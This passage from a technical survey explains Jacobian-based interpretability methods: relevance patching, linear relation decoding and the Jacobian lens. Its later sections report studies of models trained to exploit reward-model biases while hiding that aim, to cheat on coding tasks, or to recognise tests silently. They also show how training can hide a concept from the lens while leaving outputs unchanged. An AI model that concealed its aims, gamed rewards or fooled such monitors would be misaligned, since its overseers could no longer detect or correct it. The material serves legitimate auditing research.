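| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where both methods did well. The correlations were lowest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the scores are the right size.

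A less accurate slope can give better estimates of a patch's effect because patches are large changes, for which the derivative has no guaranteed advantage. With normalisation, for example, doubling an activation leaves its normalised value the same, so the true derivative along the activation itself is zero. Replacing the activation with zero would nevertheless remove its whole contribution, which the frozen slope includes and the derivative misses. The derivative is still the better choice for small changes, so the success of relevance patching doesn't make it a measure of sensitivity.

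Jafari and colleagues compute the slopes on the original prompt, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes them on the corrupted prompt and inserts clean activations into that run.

In tests of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, without the ten steps that integrated gradients used. About 100 learned features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This difference seemed to confirm that neurons are a poor unit for describing circuits.

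*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges that conclusion. Earlier studies had treated the entries of an MLP's output vector as neurons. The paper instead used the activations inside the MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, and this made the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. About 200 of these neurons, chosen with relevance patching, nearly reproduced the model's preference for the right verb form, and removing them nearly eliminated it. The researchers used the frozen slopes only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model with all its nonlinear parts active.

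## What do Jacobians averaged over many contexts reveal in language models?

Averaging Jacobians over many contexts gives a matrix that estimates how changes to an activation usually affect a language model's output. Researchers have used these matrices to predict facts about a subject and to translate activations into words, including words for intermediate steps that the model never writes. The average can differ greatly from the Jacobian in any one context, because effects that vary between contexts cancel. Tests on models with hidden behaviour have had mixed results, which depended partly on the words researchers looked for.

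### From a subject to a fact

To complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", a language model has to get from a subject to a related object. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single linear formula could do this for every subject of a relation such as "plays the instrument".

Let s be the residual stream at the subject's last token in a middle layer. Let F(s) be the final residual stream at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. If J_i is the Jacobian of F at a subject s_i, the first-order approximation for another subject is

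F(s) ≈ F(s_i) + J_i (s − s_i)

Hernandez and colleagues computed this for eight subjects and averaged the results, which gives F(s) ≈ Ws + b, where

W = average of J_i

b = average of [F(s_i) − J_i s_i]

The formula underestimated how much F changes from one subject to another. Normalisation rescales the activations on their way through the model, so the Jacobian can give the right direction of change but the wrong size. To compensate, they multiply W by a number β greater than 1, such as 2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters:

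F(s) ≈ βWs + b

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain why the scaling can change the answer. In their version, β multiplies only the difference between the new subject and the reference subjects:

F(s) ≈ average of [F(s_i) + βJ_i (s − s_i)]

The first term is the same for every subject. Unless β scales up the second term, the first dominates and the formula tends to return the same object each time. Suppose the first term is 3 for "guitar" and 1 for "trumpet", and the second term for Miles Davis is −1 for "guitar" and 0.8 for "trumpet". With β = 1, "guitar" scores higher, at 2 to 1.8, but raising β to 2.25 puts "trumpet" ahead, at 2.8 to 0.75.

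The scaled formula is no longer a first-order approximation, and with a single reference subject it would overstate the effect of a tiny change. The scaling helps only because different subjects are far apart.

### Which relations are linear?

Hernandez and colleagues collected 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts and, for each model, kept only the facts it got right. In 48% of the relations, the formula predicted the same first token as the model for most subjects. It also did better than a linear regression trained on the same number of examples.

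The formula failed for some relations that the model handled well. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many possible names for the model to encode linearly in one layer.

They also inverted the formula to edit the model's answers. To replace "trumpet" with "guitar", they calculated the change in s that should produce "guitar", made that change inside the model and checked its answer. Edits tended to succeed for the relations that the formula predicted accurately, with a correlation of 0.84. This is evidence that the model uses the directions in the formula. However, the correlation was weaker when they chose the layer and other settings to give the best predictions instead of the best edits.

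The formula can also recover facts that a model encodes but does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the fact. The model ranked the correct answer first only 2% of the time, while the formula, applied to the last mention of the subject, did so 54% of the time.

Rohweder and colleagues found an equally wide spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The formula matched the model's answers for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They argue that the formula's success depends less on the relation than on what the subject's activation already contains. To test this, they averaged Jacobians for the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with a subject in place of the brackets, and used the result to rank the model's answers to specific questions. Across 28 relations,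 the quality of this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the success of each relation's own formula, even though the ranking used no information about the relation.

Some of the successes are less impressive than they look because the test counts only the first token of the answer. When asked where people had studied, OLMo began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 subjects, so a formula that always returned "University" would have matched it 59% of the time.

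### Translating an activation into words

Researchers use a relation formula to answer one question chosen in advance. To see what an activation contains without choosing a question first, they convert the activation into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.

The simplest method is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes a residual stream vector from a middle layer, normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U to get token scores, as the model normally does only after its last layer. This assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, favours some tokens, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which uses a linear map plus a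 constant for each layer, trained to match the model's final output.

The Jacobian lens is the work of researchers at Anthropic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate it for each layer as follows:

1. Run the model on 1,000 prompts similar to its training text.
2. At each token position, compute the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to the layer's residual stream. Do this for the final residual stream at the same position and at every later one.
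3. Average these Jacobians over all the positions and prompts to get a single matrix, J.
4. To read an activation h, multiply it by J, then apply the normalisation and W_U as in the logit lens.
5. Sort the tokens by score and read off the highest.

As a formula, this is

token scores = W_U norm(Jh)

The logit lens is the special case where J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. Suppose the final step takes the score for "spider" from the first coordinate, but a middle layer stores the concept in the second, so h = (0, 1). The logit lens then gives "spider" a score of 0. If later layers usually add twice the second coordinate to the first, the first row of J is (1, 2), and the Jacobian lens gives a score of 2 before normalisation.

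Each row of W_U J is the lens vector for one token. Ignoring normalisation, this vector is the average gradient of that token's score with respect to the activation. Its dot product with the activation h is therefore a directional derivative along h, like gradient times input, except that the gradient is averaged over other contexts.

The lens also omits the constant b that the relation formulas include, so it ranks the words an activation tends to promote but does not predict the model's output. The detached Jacobian in the previous section reproduces the output exactly, but only for one prompt.

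Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the results 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the ranking in successively later layers.

The tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of such intermediate steps, which is unsurprising because it is trained to predict the model's output. The logit lens showed much of the same content as the Jacobian lens but was less reliable, especially in earlier layers.

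### Swapping one concept for another

The lens could produce a readable list of words that is irrelevant to the model's answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The lens ranked "Soccer" highly just before the model gave that answer. They swapped the activation's components along the lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby". If an activation contains 3 units of the first vector and 0.5 of the second, the swap gives it 0.5 of the first and 3 of the second and leaves the rest unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

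They compared these swaps with changes along concept vectors that they had made without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the concept vector by a combination of 16 lens vectors with positive weights. This lens component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. They scaled all the changes to the same size and counted how often the new item reached the model's top five outputs:

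| What the swap used | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| Lens component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The effect of the remainder fell to zero when they also stopped later layers from restoring the concept along the lens vectors.

Part of this result follows from how they split the vectors. The remainder is at right angles to the 16 lens vectors, so its average first-order effect on those tokens is zero. Even so, the result shows that averaged derivatives can predict what fairly large changes do in contexts that were not part of the average.

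Swapping intermediate steps provides stronger evidence, because the lens vector for "spider" describes the tendency to write "spider", not "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps made the expected new answer the model's top output in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer did, so the swaps are unlikely to have worked mainly because the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer, "8".

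Other tasks did not depend on the lens vectors. When the model read a Spanish passage, replacing the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed which language it named and which author it suggested. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model also wrapped lines at the right width when the lens showed no numbers, although the line's length appeared in the lens when a question required it. The model may therefore be using information that does not appear in the lens.

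Gurnee and colleagues compare the representations found with the lens to a global workspace, a proposed mechanism of consciousness that makes selected information available to many processes in the brain. They take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

### Concepts that the lens can miss

The lens has one vector per token, so it covers only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two words, which the reader has to put together. Gurnee and colleagues propose ways to create vectors for longer phrases but expect that better ones are possible. The lens also gives a list of concepts without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without any indication that the spider has the legs.

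In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or whether they contain such concepts but the average Jacobian doesn't reveal them. Some readouts in later layers make no sense either. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next token instead of intermediate steps.

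Swaps were also less successful when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens. One experiment applied the same swap to prompts that asked different questions about a concept, such as the capital, language and continent of France. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the strength of the swap was doubled. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may represent small numbers in directions that don't match the lens vectors for those words.

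### Why should an average describe any one context?

Positive and negative effects cancel in an average Jacobian, so the average can be wrong in every context. It can also respond to more directions than any of the individual Jacobians. For example, if one Jacobian passes on only the first coordinate of its input and another only the second, their average passes on half of each.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, checked this in four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle block to the last one, on text ranging from poems to code. The singular values of the average Jacobian (the sizes of its strongest responses) had a clearly different pattern from those of the individual Jacobians. Skifstad and colleagues found similar output directions within single blocks, but the two results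 are compatible because their similarity score did not include input directions.

Ostrow and colleagues then worked out which directions the average preserves. For a direction v of length one, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = magnitude × consistency across tokens × consistency across contexts

The magnitude is the average size of the effect of a step along v, over all contexts and later tokens. The second factor is the share of this that remains after averaging over the later tokens in each context, and the third is the share of the rest that remains after averaging over contexts. Both shares lie between 0 and 1. This example uses two contexts and the effects on one output at two later tokens:

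| Effects in context 1 | Effects in context 2 | Magnitude | Consistency across tokens | Consistency across contexts | Response of the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4, −2 | 4, −2 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 4 | −2, −2 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The first direction gets the strongest response even though its effects are the smallest on average. A topic that influences a whole paragraph would resemble the first row, grammatical information that matters for only a word or two the second, and a concept whose effect depends on an earlier instruction the third.

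These three factors do not include how much activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favours can account for almost none of the variance or almost all of it. So it is not surprising that the lens component of a concept vector could have a strong effect while accounting for only 6–7% of the variance.

The researchers tested the lens on text they had not used to compute it. In all four open models, the lens's leading directions scored higher than random directions on all three factors. They also trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which they controlled how long each hidden state lasted. The lens ranked the states in the order the theory predicted, with the longest-lasting first.

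The product formula explains what the lens selects, but it holds for any collection of matrices, so it doesn't show that the model treats the selected directions specially. Showing that takes experiments such as the swaps. The tests on open models covered only one layer per model and used a lens computed from one dataset. Ostrow and colleagues also propose variants of the lens that favour information changing quickly from token to token.

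### Local and averaged Jacobians compared

The obvious alternative is to use the exact Jacobian for the prompt in question. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, compared the two on six sets of prompts from Gurnee and colleagues. Each prompt has an intended word that a good readout should contain, such as an unstated intermediate step, a planned rhyme or the correct spelling of a misspelled word. The table gives the result for the averaged Jacobian first and the local one second:

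| Model | KL divergence from the model's output | Intended word in the top ten | Typical rank of the intended word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 10.4 → 6.8 | 41% → 41% | 462 → 466 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 7.3 → 4.1 | 51% → 39% | 251 → 461 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 4.7 → 3.3 | 60% → 48% | 24 → 187 |

The local Jacobian came closer to the model's actual output in all three models. The averaged Jacobian was better at ranking the intended word near the top in OLMo and Llama, with little difference in Qwen. But the local Jacobian ranked the intended word first more often in Qwen and OLMo.

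The results also depended on the task. For intermediate results in arithmetic, the local Jacobian gave the intended number a median rank of 1 in Qwen, 1 in OLMo and 3 in Llama, compared with 35, 7 and 7 for the averaged Jacobian. The averaged Jacobian was much better for concepts in multilingual text. The theory of Ostrow and colleagues implies that averaging would remove much of a number's effect if that effect depends strongly on the sum the number appears in.

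Mackey and colleagues suggest that details of the prompt add noise to the local Jacobian. Normalisation may also make the local Jacobian perform worse, because the exact derivative along an activation misses what the next attention layer does with that activation, for the reason given in the previous section. Jacobians from other contexts don't have this problem with the activation being read. In any case, both methods multiply a derivative by the whole activation, which is far too large a step for local accuracy to guarantee a good result.

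Mackey and colleagues also compared the averaged Jacobian with the logit lens. The table shows how often the intended word was in the top ten, with the logit lens first and the Jacobian lens second:

| Task | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts with an unstated step | 25% → 57% | 35% → 37% | 24% → 37% |
| Arithmetic | 68% → 32% | 80% → 44% | 36% → 64% |
| Misspelled words | 20% → 11% | 30% → 73% | 88% → 70% |
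| All six tasks | 37% → 40% | 50% → 48% | 55% → 60% |

Across all the tasks, the Jacobian lens did slightly better than a simpler method in two models and slightly worse in the third. Its advantage was clearest on factual prompts with an unstated step, the kind that Gurnee and colleagues used for many of their swaps. These three models are probably much smaller than the Claude models, so the results don't contradict Gurnee and colleagues' findings, but they show that the Jacobian lens isn't always better.

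### Looking for hidden behaviour

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the lens could reveal behaviour that a model's answers conceal. In one test, they used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide this aim. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. The words "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 lens tokens even at the start of answers to unrelated questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens did not find either word in the model with the hidden aim.

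Another test used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When the model began to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly". Later safety training reduced this signal without removing it. The signal did not appear on prompts unrelated to coding.

The researchers knew what was hidden in both models, so they knew which words to count. An auditor would have to decide which words are suspicious without knowing what was hidden. The auditor may also lack the right prompts to reveal a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* makes this point about prompts when it describes earlier audits with the lens.

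An independent test shows how much the choice of words matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model with known hidden evaluation awareness, meaning that it can recognise a test without mentioning this. A marker in the model's output served as the correct answer, and the researchers used the lens at the start of the reply to predict it. They compared a readout from Anthropic with one based on a longer word list. The scores are AUCs, the probability that a case with the marker scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5:

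| Test set | Anthropic's readout | Longer word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| BBH | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Triggers | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Both readouts used the lens on the same model, so the first readout's near-chance median does not show that the lens lacked useful information. But even the longer list did little better than guessing on one of the four test sets.

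Researchers have also used the lens to check whether training changed what a model treats as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept statements in its prompt. Before this training, words related to falsehood appeared in the lens much more often when the prompt contained a false statement, but afterward they appeared about as rarely for false statements as for true ones. This is consistent with the trained model accepting the false statements, but the absence of these words is weaker evidence than their presence would be, because the lens can miss information that a model uses.

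The researchers had also computed the lens on the original model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models trained to have quirks, and it too computes its lenses on the models that these were trained from. Using one lens for several models makes their readouts easier to compare, but it assumes that training has not changed the average Jacobian much.

### Changing the readout without changing the output

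Mackey and colleagues show that someone could also hide a concept from the lens deliberately. The lens has the same weakness as input gradients, because the model's behaviour on real activations doesn't determine its derivatives in directions that real activations never take. They prove that, under mild conditions, for almost any chosen lens there is a smooth function that has that lens and gives the same outputs as the model on all real activations.

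They then showed that a trained model can come close to this. They added a small set of trainable weights to Llama-3.2 3B and used the sentence "time flies like an arrow, fruit flies like a banana". After training, "banana" fell to rank 83 in the lens and the unrelated word "toaster" rose to first place. The model's most likely continuation didn't change, and the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities was only about 0.0006. The demonstration covers a single sentence and required access to the model's weights, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would hide a concept this way.

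Restricting the Jacobians to directions that real activations take would block this kind of manipulation, but it made the lens much less useful. The share of intended words in the top ten fell from 40% to 27% in Qwen, from 48% to 19% in OLMo and from 60% to 37% in Llama. In the later layers, the restricted Jacobians varied so much between contexts that averaging largely cancelled them out.
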